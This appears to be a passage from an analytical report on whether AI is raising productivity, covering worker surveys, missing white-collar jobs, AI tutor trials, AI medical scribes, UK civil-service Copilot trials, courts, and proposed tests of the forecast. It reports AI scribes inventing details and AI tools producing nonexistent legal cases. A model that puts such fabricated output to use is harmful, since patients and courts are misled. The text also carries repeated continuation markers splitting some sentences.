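At the insurer, 40% of the handlers use AI. Suppose they spend a quarter of their time on tasks AI can help with, AI saves 30% of that time, and they use half of the saved time productively. The gain across all handlers is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5%.

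A better model that saves 45% of the time instead of 30% would raise the gain to 2.25%. Getting 80% of the handlers to use the old model, and putting three-quarters of the saved time to good use, would raise the gain to 4.5%. This comparison illustrates the forecast's argument about causes. But a better model may also help with more tasks, and if it doubled the suitable share of the work, the gain would double.

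Turning adoption into profit is harder still. If each of the 200 handlers costs £50,000 a year, a 1.5% gain is worth £150,000, or three handlers' pay. Licences for everyone at £30 a month cost £72,000 a year. The insurer comes out £78,000 ahead if three people leave and it doesn't replace them, but its costs rise by £72,000 if all 200 stay and read the reports more carefully. Customers may then get fairer decisions, but an insurer doesn't earn more by settling more claims.

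Competition can also keep gains from showing up in profits. If every insurer cuts its costs by the same amount and lowers its premiums to match, customers benefit and no insurer's profit changes. Flat profits are therefore weaker evidence than flat productivity that AI isn't producing gains.

Workers' estimates of the time they save are much higher than any gain the executives see. In LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026), a survey of 3,001 professional employees, AI users said they saved 19% of their working week and put 72% of that time into other work. Together, these figures imply that they put almost 14% of their week into extra work. Either much of that work is worth little or the savings are smaller than people think, and both seem likely. Programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

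Employees spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users in Gallup's November survey spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. The Saudi newspaper Okaz gives more figures from the survey, which covered 21,648 employees. Among frequent users, 52% spent less time gathering information and 47% spent less time writing. But 21% spent more time checking and correcting what AI produced, and 83% spent just as long in meetings, which an employee can't shorten alone.

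The time savings are also uneven. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of the hours saved. Three-quarters of workers in information and technology saved an hour or more, compared with about a quarter in health care. An employer with many workers who save eight hours or more should notice a difference, but most employers have few such workers. The survey used volunteers from an online panel, so the exact shares are uncertain.

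Comparing AI users with other workers would exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the users were more likely to have good jobs already (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*).

### Do heavy users show what everyone else is missing?

OpenAI sees unused potential in these differences. In January 2026 it compared subscribers to the same plan, ChatGPT Plus. Users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's "thinking capabilities" as the median user, measured in reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while it works towards an answer. They used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages.

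A count of tokens measures computing, not value. A claims handler who attaches the policy and gets a usable letter on the first attempt uses fewer tokens than a colleague who forgets it and has to ask five times. Heavy users may also have different jobs. A programmer can give a model hard problems all day, while a florist on the same plan may need only one supplier's email translated. A large gap in token use therefore doesn't mean that lighter users are failing to use AI where it would help them.

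OpenAI's employees used 15 times as much as the typical Plus user. The company treats this as a sign that the overhang is even larger than its main figure. It could equally mean that people who build AI have work unusually well suited to it.

OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Time saved is a closer measure of value than usage, but the difference may partly reflect the work people do, since they probably try the data-analysis tool because they have data to analyse. Among active users at companies that pay for ChatGPT, 19% had never used that tool, and some of them may never have needed it.

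The technology analyst Benedict Evans instead interprets light use as a sign that the product does not yet fit most people's needs. He thinks OpenAI must build something people want to use, whereas OpenAI thinks people must learn to use what they have. If OpenAI is right that typical users lack only skill, a good training course should make them much more productive with the same product, but if Evans is right, they will go back to their old habits after the course.

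The evidence on training slightly favours OpenAI. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 83% of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without. LSE and Protiviti found that trained employees saved 22% of their hours, compared with 13% for untrained employees. But training wasn't assigned at random in either survey, and employers probably train the people whose work suits AI best.

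Evans has a good example too. Use of ChatGPT's thinking models surged once the product began choosing them for users. His reading can be consistent with the forecast, since a product that fits people's work better could be a better harness around the same model. But it contradicts the idea that anyone who bothers to learn can already get the value. If many people have little work that a chatbot can help with, the overhang is smaller than one would infer from OpenAI's sevenfold gap.

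### Engineers inside the customer's office

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic launched deployment companies, which place engineers inside customers' businesses to build AI systems around the work there. At the insurer, an engineer might sit with the handlers for a week and find that most burst-pipe claims spend four days waiting for a manager's approval. She could connect the model to the claims records, have it prepare small claims for immediate approval, and agree with the managers which cases it must pass to a person. She could then test the system on 2,000 old claims whose outcomes the insurer knows.

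The insurer pays for all of this framing once and benefits every time a claim arrives. Much of it will also remain useful after the model is replaced. When a better model comes out, the engineer can run it on the same 2,000 claims and know by the evening whether to switch.

Whether such companies shorten the transfer lag for the whole economy depends on how much of their work they can reuse. Suppose the first system costs an insurer £600,000 and saves it £300,000 a year, so the insurer recovers its money in two years. If half of the work carries over to the next insurer, the second system costs £300,000 and that insurer recovers its money in one year. But if every insurer keeps its records differently and has its own approval rules, each project takes as long as the last, and the supply of good engineers limits how fast AI spreads.

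The launches support the view that a strong model is not enough, and they show that transfer still takes a lot of skilled labour. To measure what the engineers add, a deployment company would have to compare an office that had them with a similar office that had only the model.

McKinsey's survey gives some indirect evidence. In it, 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Tinkoff and colleagues call this group high performers. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the other respondents.

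Most respondents who had redesigned their work had not reached the high performers' level of profit. The survey had 92 high performers and 1,429 other respondents, and about 68 of the high performers and 357 of the others had redesigned their work. About 16% of those who had redesigned were therefore high performers, roughly seven times the rate among those who hadn't. That is a large difference, but profitable companies may simply have more money for redesigning, and McKinsey sells advice on how to do it.

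The share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on profit stayed at about 37% and the share of high performers at about 6%. Many respondents do see savings in individual parts of the business. About four in ten of those whose organisations use AI in supply chains said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10% or less. Such savings can easily be too small to notice in a whole company's accounts, especially as one in five respondents said the cost of running AI was already limiting its use.

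### Is AI behind the missing white-collar jobs?

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The report points to AI as a possible cause.

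A small change in the assumed growth rate could create or remove most of the gap. If there were 50 million such jobs in early 2020, for example, assuming growth of 1.5% a year instead of 1.2% would raise the expected number for late 2026 by about a million. The fall of 700,000 is the more solid figure because it doesn't depend on a trend.

AI is unlikely to have started that decline. In April 2023, ChatGPT was only five months old, and even late that year only 3% to 5% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services, according to the Census figures that Willison charted. Interest rates had also risen steeply, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. AI could have contributed more in 2025 and 2026, when its use was much wider, but the total isn't enough to tell how much.

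Payroll data on young workers are stronger evidence of an effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The comparison allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze can't easily explain the fall. But there had been an unusual hiring boom in some of those occupations, such as programming, and the Danish records show no similar effect.

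Most executives say AI hasn't changed employment at their firms, but they could miss a drop in hiring caused by AI. An insurer that used to hire ten trainees a year and now hires six may never record that AI was the reason. Companies can also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes research that found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity, although some companies are still cutting jobs. A company's announcement that AI has replaced staff is therefore weak evidence that AI is doing their work.

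AI probably accounts for some of the missing hiring, particularly of young people in exposed occupations, but the evidence doesn't support attributing most of the 1.5 million to it. Employers expected to cut jobs faster than they did. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents thought AI would reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that only 14% saw a reduction, and 39% now expect one in the coming year.

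## How fast are schools, hospitals, courts and governments changing?

Staff in public institutions have quickly started using AI, but the institutions have changed few of their procedures. Results from trials of AI tutors range from gains to losses, and how teachers built the tool into their lessons probably explains more of the difference than which model it used. Software that drafts doctors' notes has spread fast and saves some doctors a few minutes a day. British civil servants say an AI assistant saves them time, but evaluations haven't shown that the public gets better or faster service.

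### What makes these institutions different

An insurer can try an AI system on a tenth of its claims and drop it if it loses money, but a government office has to treat people equally, so it needs to know beforehand whether the system works worse for some of them. Ontario's government, for example, plans to use facial recognition to check the identity of people who register for online services, and its rules require tests on representative data. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the vendor's test sample was too small and didn't reflect the province's population, so the system might reject people from some groups more often.

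People can also appeal decisions. If an office refuses someone a benefit, an official may have to give reasons that a tribunal can examine, and a low score from a model is unlikely to be enough. Procurement rules make public bodies compare bidders against written requirements, which can go out of date before anyone signs a contract. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licences over a document that software drafted.

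Results are slow to appear as well. A school may wait years to learn whether its pupils remember what they practised. Checks on institutions are also slow. The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. AI companies will have replaced their models several times before the first follow-up.

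### Staff change before procedures do

When Ontario public servants used popular AI websites between April and August 2025, 94% of that use was on sites their employer hadn't approved. The other 6% was on Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the only approved tool. Staff visited 400 AI websites in those months, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. Only 1,800 of the 55,000 staff had taken the government's optional course on responsible AI use.

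This kind of adoption leaves the institution's procedures unchanged, and nobody collects the mistakes or tells colleagues about them. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, instead offered training with its roll-out of Copilot. More than 2,000 people finished the training within a day, Computer Weekly reports.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI in education reported in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, describes a trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial of a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

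The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit assigned at random | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
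| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo | Assistant built on GPT-4o |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at least once |
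| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in maths | −0.37 SD in grades among sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers prepared each lesson by setting goals and writing starting questions for pupils. In class, they explained the goals, had pupils work through the material in pairs with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in the comparison group received the same one-day training, so training alone can't explain the gain. But the AI lessons also introduced tablets or computers and work in pairs, so the trial measured the combined effect of these changes and Gemini. The plausible range for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

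Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD a pupil started above the average. If the relationship is linear, the gain would be about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above average and 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below.

The Tennessee pupils used Khan Academy in remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes that their schools already held. Khanmigo was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI.

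At Maryland, instructors chose which course materials the AI assistant could draw on. By default, it gave direct answers. Another setting guided students towards the answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of the semester. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that grades were 4.12 points out of 100 lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses, the difference was 2.88 points, which could more easily be due to chance.

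Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that a tool so few students opened could do so much damage. If the whole loss fell on the 15% who used it, they would have lost about 27 points each on average (4.12 ÷ 0.15), which is hard to believe. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, suggests another explanation in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Students who were offered the assistant may have concluded that AI was acceptable and turned to other chatbots. A few strict markers may also have affected the result, since each group had only 15 instructors. The trial is good evidence that access alone didn't raise grades, but much weaker evidence that the assistant lowered them.

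### Was it the lesson or the model?

A weak model can't be the main reason for the results in Tennessee and Maryland, because use was low and a better tutor doesn't help a student who never opens it. Current models can teach students who work with them. In *StudentBench* (2026), people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. But both kinds of tutor received a list of each student's earlier mistakes, whereas a pupil in an ordinary classroom would have to explain those mistakes to the tutor.

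The best evidence for framing comes from a fourth trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, with technical help from the researchers. Some built tutors that asked for the student's reasoning before giving an answer. Others had students question simulated managers or customers. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.

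The trial overlapped with Maryland's and also took place in universities. The results differ by more than half a standard deviation, but Li and colleagues compared the instructors' tools with ordinary teaching rather than a generic chatbot, so they didn't test design on its own. They also measured exam scores, while the Maryland trial used course grades.

Superficial changes to how an AI tutor is presented may do very little. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening its tutor, Khanmigo, automatically shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in the same district that built AI help into the practice after a mistake. Pupils did better on their next attempt, but there was only marginal evidence that they remembered more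 later.

Involving teachers doesn't guarantee that students benefit either. FutureEd describes a trial in which teachers were given an AI assistant for work such as planning lessons. Their students became less motivated, and the students of weaker teachers scored lower in final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, thinks some teachers relied on the assistant too much.

Local conditions explain part of the difference between the three trials. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a useful tutor had more to add there than in Tennessee, where many comparison pupils already practised with other maths software. Gemini was also probably a stronger model than GPT-4o, but framing explains more than the model does, because it determined whether students used the AI at all. None of the trials gave the same lessons to two groups with different models, so nobody can measure how much framing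 or the model contributed.

### Software that writes doctors' notes

An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. Hospitals took up these tools quickly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* mentions one American organisation that used a scribe in more than 300,000 visits within ten weeks. Scribes fit into visits that already take place and relieve doctors of a task many dislike.

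AI scribes save doctors less time than the speed of their adoption might suggest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without a scribe. Those using DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors using either scribe reported less exhaustion.

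Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla saved time only in those visits, and every note takes equally long to write, it cut note-writing time in those visits by roughly a third. Using it in more visits might therefore save more time overall, although doctors may have chosen the visits where it worked best.

A larger study, without random assignment, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours, or 80 minutes in a 40-hour week. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports that they also saw half a patient more per week. If a visit takes 20 minutes, the extra patients took up only about ten of the 80 minutes saved. The rest may have let doctors go home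 earlier, which helps them but doesn't shorten the waiting list.

The quality of the notes is a bigger concern. In a study at the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and a group of human note takers wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them (NEJM Clinician). The AI notes scored lower in all five cases (HealthDay, 2026). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI scribes, because in a clinic a doctor would correct their drafts, and people writing their own notes would have another patient waiting.

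Ontario's tests had worse results. Nine of the 20 AI scribes the province approved had invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 had recorded the wrong drug, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). These tests also used simulated conversations.

Liability is holding back the next step for AI scribes, which is to file notes without a doctor reading them. The doctor who signs a note remains fully responsible for it, so someone has to check every draft for errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. Another of its drafts advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy. If a note takes four minutes to write and one minute to check, even a perfect scribe can save only three minutes until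 the hospital and its insurers agree that some notes no longer need checking.

### How much time do civil servants save?

The British government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for three months from the end of September 2024. Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* reported that it saved each employee 26 minutes a day, though later evaluations found smaller savings.

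DWP, the UK department responsible for benefits and pensions, surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without it, and compared the two groups statistically. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. However, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (Technology Record) notes that the department didn't assign licences at random or measure anything before the trial, and that it relied on what staff said about their own work.

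HMRC allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random. It then adjusted its estimate to account for some people using Copilot much more than others, and because keen users may be more likely to answer a survey. The adjusted estimate was about 60 minutes saved a week, or 12 a day, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. The jobs differed between these trials, so better checking may not explain the whole fall from 26 minutes a day to 12. HMRC's figure also still relies on what participants reported.

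The Department for Business and Trade looked most closely at how staff used the time Copilot saved. It issued 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers, and gathered evidence through diaries, interviews and observed exercises, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Some tasks took longer with Copilot because its output was poor. Staff also did some extra work only because they had the tool. The department found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement.

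None of these figures measures a service to the public. DWP's trial excluded jobcentre and other frontline staff, so it couldn't show whether anyone received a benefit sooner. To find out, the department would have to give AI to some offices at random and compare them with the others on how long claims take and how many decisions tribunals overturn.

### Courts

Judges in England and Wales have had Copilot Chat on their work computers since 2025. Under the judiciary's guidance, they may use it to summarise long texts but are advised not to use it for legal research, and they are personally responsible for whatever they issue. Later that year, the tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed in *Evans v HMRC* that he had used AI to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries and had made the decision himself. The dispute was about which documents one side had to hand over, and he could settle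 it on paper without judging whether a witness was honest. That made it a sensible case for a first use, but much of what courts do doesn't meet those conditions.

Lawyers and people representing themselves have moved faster, with worse results. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The claimant had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor hadn't checked it. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings about invented material, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. The database doesn't give an error rate, because it contains only the errors that somebody caught and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

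Anyone with access to a law library can check in minutes whether a case exists. A better model would invent fewer cases, but courts could catch nearly all the invented ones now by requiring lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite. It would still take a trained reader to notice that a lawyer had misdescribed a real case.

### Is the slowness waste or protection?

The Maryland trial is a good argument for caution. The university, which has about 40,000 students, had considered giving its assistant to every instructor, but Rice asked for a trial first. If the estimated loss across all courses is real, students would have lost nearly three points each on average after an immediate roll-out. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university, so the roll-out would also have widened a gap the university wants to close.

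The same trial can also support the case against waiting. Students took the courses in autumn 2025, but the results came out in October 2026 and describe an assistant built on an old model, which students mostly used without its tutor setting. Students could use ChatGPT or Gemini throughout, so the university delayed only the tool it could control. Waiting does even more harm where the alternative is poor. Google and Fab AI equate the gain in Sierra Leone with more than a year of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries, and a pupil who misses it may leave school before the next study is finished.

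A slow procedure protects people only if its findings can change the decision. When Ontario bought AI scribes, evaluators found errors in the notes from most of the vendors it later approved. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no independent audit report or security certificate, and five had left out required risk and privacy assessments. The C.D. Howe Institute considers the errors manageable if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. That is reasonable, but Ontario's buyers weren't disciplined, so patients waited for a formal procurement that gave them little protection.

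Institutions can also use a delay in adopting AI to test whether it works. Li and colleagues randomly assigned classes to start using AI at once or one term later, and compared the two groups to see whether the tools worked.

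## What evidence would confirm or refute the forecast?

Companies and researchers could test most of the forecast within a few years, but they would have to plan the tests before they know the results. The table gives a test for each of the three claims.

| Claim | Measure | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects arrive earlier than forecasters expected | Dates of effects, compared with forecasts recorded beforehand | Most effects arrive before the median forecast date | Most arrive on time or late, even if test scores and AI revenue beat forecasts |
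| The transfer lag shrinks | Months from a capability's first demonstration to a fixed level of use or benefit | Newer capabilities get there clearly faster than similar older ones | Lags stay the same or grow |
| Framing and feedback loops cause most of the shrinkage | Randomised trials that vary the model and the framing | Better framing saves more time than a new model does, including on new tasks | The new model saves more, or the gain from framing disappears on new tasks |

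### Comparing effects with earlier forecasts

If forecasters have no bias, about half of all effects should arrive before their median forecast dates. Out of 20 effects, 15 or more would arrive early by chance only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that AI progress is moving into these areas faster than expected. The evidence would be weaker if the effects were related, because one surprise, such as a cheap and reliable agent, could bring several forward together.

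Executives surveyed in late 2025 predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years. Researchers could check this forecast in 2028, and company accounts would be better evidence than the executives' own estimates.

Researchers also have to choose which forecast to use, because forecasters change their minds. In 2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. An effect could therefore arrive earlier than the 2025 forecast implied but later than the 2026 forecast implied. It makes sense to fix the forecast date first and report later forecasts alongside it.

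### Measuring the lag

To measure a lag, researchers need a capability threshold, a level of use in practice and a date for each. These dates are unusually clear in mathematics. The table uses FrontierMath scores and two effects on research: the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and OpenAI's release of hundreds of papers that October. Lags are in whole calendar months.

| Capability threshold on FrontierMath | Reached by | Lag to the first famous result | Lag to hundreds of papers |
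|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | December 2024 | 17 months | 22 months |
| 40% | December 2025 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 90% | September 2026 | −4 months | 1 month |

The lag to the same famous result ranges from minus four to 17 months, depending on which benchmark score is chosen as the threshold. A negative lag means that the effect didn't require that score, or that the system behind the effect was ahead of the published scores. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI used an internal model. Anyone who picks a threshold after seeing the dates can find almost any lag they want. Researchers should choose several thresholds beforehand and conclude that the lag is shrinking only if it shrinks for most of them.

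To look for a trend, researchers would need to compare capabilities of the same kind, such as completing software tasks that take a person one, two and four hours. For each task length, they would record when a model first succeeded 80% of the time and when, say, a tenth of software companies routinely gave such tasks to AI.

*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index in which Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research in August, up from under 1% in February. The test needs this kind of series, with monthly figures in between. But staff at AI companies can use a model before outsiders test it, so researchers who date the capability by METR's published results may find a lag that is far too short.

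Including recent capabilities can also make the average lag appear to shrink when it hasn't. Suppose five capabilities from January 2024 took 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months to reach a chosen level of use, an average of 18. Five more appear in January 2026 and will take just as long. By December 2026, only the fastest of the new group has reached that level, so the group's average lag appears to be six months. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the share of each group that reached that level within the same period, which is one in five for both groups after 11 months.

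### Separating the model from the framing

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment that is a good small-scale version of the trial companies need. They improved a harness, trained the model and tested every combination on 72 travel-planning tasks kept out of development. With a small Qwen model, the average score was 0.16 at the start, 0.30 with the better harness, 0.29 with the trained model and 0.38 with both. With a larger Qwen model, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.44 with the better harness, 0.45 with the trained model and 0.45 with both.

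An experimenter who tested only the harness on the larger model would have credited the harness with 12 points and missed that training alone made it unnecessary. This design still doesn't fully separate the effects of the harness and training, because the model trained on records of work done in the better harness. When Tian and colleagues trained a model on records with shuffled answers, it scored below the untrained model, so not just any training produces the gain.

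An insurer with 40 claims teams could run a field trial, randomly assigning ten teams to each combination of old or new model and old or new framing. It should assign whole teams, because colleagues who sit together share tips. Teams with the old framing should get as much training and attention as those with the new framing. The insurer would record how many months each group takes to reach a target, such as settling 80% of small burst-pipe claims correctly within two days.

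| | Old framing | New framing |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 months | 6 months |
| New model | 9 months | 4 months |

In these invented results, the new framing saves six months with the old model and five with the new one, while the new model saves three months with the old framing and two with the new one. That would support the claim about causes. All the teams should run the trial at the same time, because results can change over time. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, an unchanged system's score moved by as much as 0.05 from one night to another. Reruns also varied in Liu and Han's tests, so the trial needs to report the spread among the ten teams in each group.

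A staggered rollout can isolate the effect of the feedback loop. All 40 teams use the same agent on the same frozen model. The insurer draws lots to decide which ten teams start the loop each month from January to April. Once a team starts, a senior handler checks its decisions every week and an engineer revises the agent's instructions. By the end of February, ten teams have had two months of the loop, ten have had one and 20 have had none. A cold spell that doubles the number of burst pipes affects all the teams, so it won't look like an effect of the loop when the groups are compared.

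If the teams with the loop improve no faster than the teams still waiting for it, that counts against the forecast. If they do improve faster, the insurer still has to compare that gain with the gain from a model upgrade, which it can measure by giving the next new model to a randomly chosen half of the teams.

Following people who choose when to adopt AI is easier than running a trial, but less convincing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The study compares each person with their own past, so better workers adopting AI first can't explain the increase. But people may adopt a tool just when they take on work that suits it, and the models were improving too. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so any trial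 should count time spent checking that output.

### Can an agent halve its failures in a month?

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will halve "its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work", with no upgrade to its model. This forecast comes close to testing the claim about causes. Benaich calls it a practical measure of continual learning, meaning that a system keeps improving with experience.

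The wording leaves a lot open, including what counts as a new task. In a strict test, the company would save a copy of the agent, with its instructions and notes, on the first day. A month later, it would give that copy and the current agent the same requests, which neither has seen. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which agent wrote them, and the company would check its records to confirm that both used the same version of the model. If the old copy fails on 20% of requests and the current agent on 10% or less, the agent has met the forecast. The old copy needs to be tested again because the requests may have become easier during the month.

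The forecast also doesn't specify who may make the changes. If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions every Friday and the failure rate halves, that would support the claim about framing and feedback but wouldn't show that the agent can learn by itself.

The company would need roughly 200 requests for each version to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, and about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. It would need more to show that the rate had fallen by at least half, rather than by any amount. An agent that already failed rarely could therefore meet the forecast without anyone being able to prove it.

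Experiments with unchanged models have produced smaller improvements so far:

| Experiment | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, first and fourth attempts at the same banking requests (Tablan and colleagues) | 73% | 51% | 31% |
| GLM-5.1 with different tools, context and feedback on 100 software repairs (Benaich) | 47.5% | 34.5% | 27% |

The banking agent improved because it saw the same requests again and received a perfect correction after each failure, so its improvement is weak evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

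Worse feedback can cancel the benefit of letting an agent's harness evolve. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63.7% of a set of software repairs with an unchanged harness, 67.3% when the harness evolved using pass-or-fail results, and 61.7% when the system generated its own feedback. Customers often don't explain what went wrong, so an agent working for them may have to guess.

Some evidence suggests that improvements can carry over to new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that evolved on 50 software tasks and then ran on the full set of 500. With GPT-5.4, results improved in eight of the 12 software projects that supplied the tasks and got worse in one. Results on the largest project improved by 10.8 percentage points, although few of its tasks were used during evolution.

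A good test of learning must also prevent an agent from relying on what it already knew. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 invented text games with odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. Half the games change their characters or layout each time but keep the rules, and agents tended to learn more slowly in those. An insurer could test its agent the same way, by changing the customers and leaks but keeping the policy the same.

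An agent can also appear to learn because it gets a second attempt. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents work through series of five linked professional assignments. Letting them revise failed work once, with feedback, raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. Some of that gain may have come from the extra attempt alone. A fair comparison would let another group revise failed work once without feedback.

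Benaich's team will grade its own forecast in 2027. According to the State of AI Report, the team never edits a forecast's wording after publication, and it gives a "partial" when the direction was right but a specific condition wasn't met. Five of the ten forecasts from 2025 were partials. This forecast might well get the same grade if an agent cut its failures by 30%, or halved them only on familiar requests. Even a clear success would show only that one agent had met the forecast's conditions. To confirm the claim about causes, typical agents would have to improve, and by more than a new model would have improved them.

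### What could make the results misleading?

Many AI products switch models without telling the customer, so a company may wrongly think it has frozen the model. Researchers can reduce this risk by paying for a fixed, dated version and recording which version produced each answer. They can also run the same 50 test claims every morning and look for sudden changes. A model with downloadable weights is safer still, since a company can keep its own copy.

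Volunteers usually differ from other workers. In Anthropic's Economic Index survey (2026), about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. A trial can avoid much of this bias by assigning whole teams at random and counting everyone in them, including those who never open the tool. Counting only active users would limit the results to people who liked the tool.

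Spending is also a poor measure of value. An insurer, for example, should instead record how many days it takes to pay claims and how many it wrongly refuses, and subtract the cost of licences, engineers and checking from any gains.

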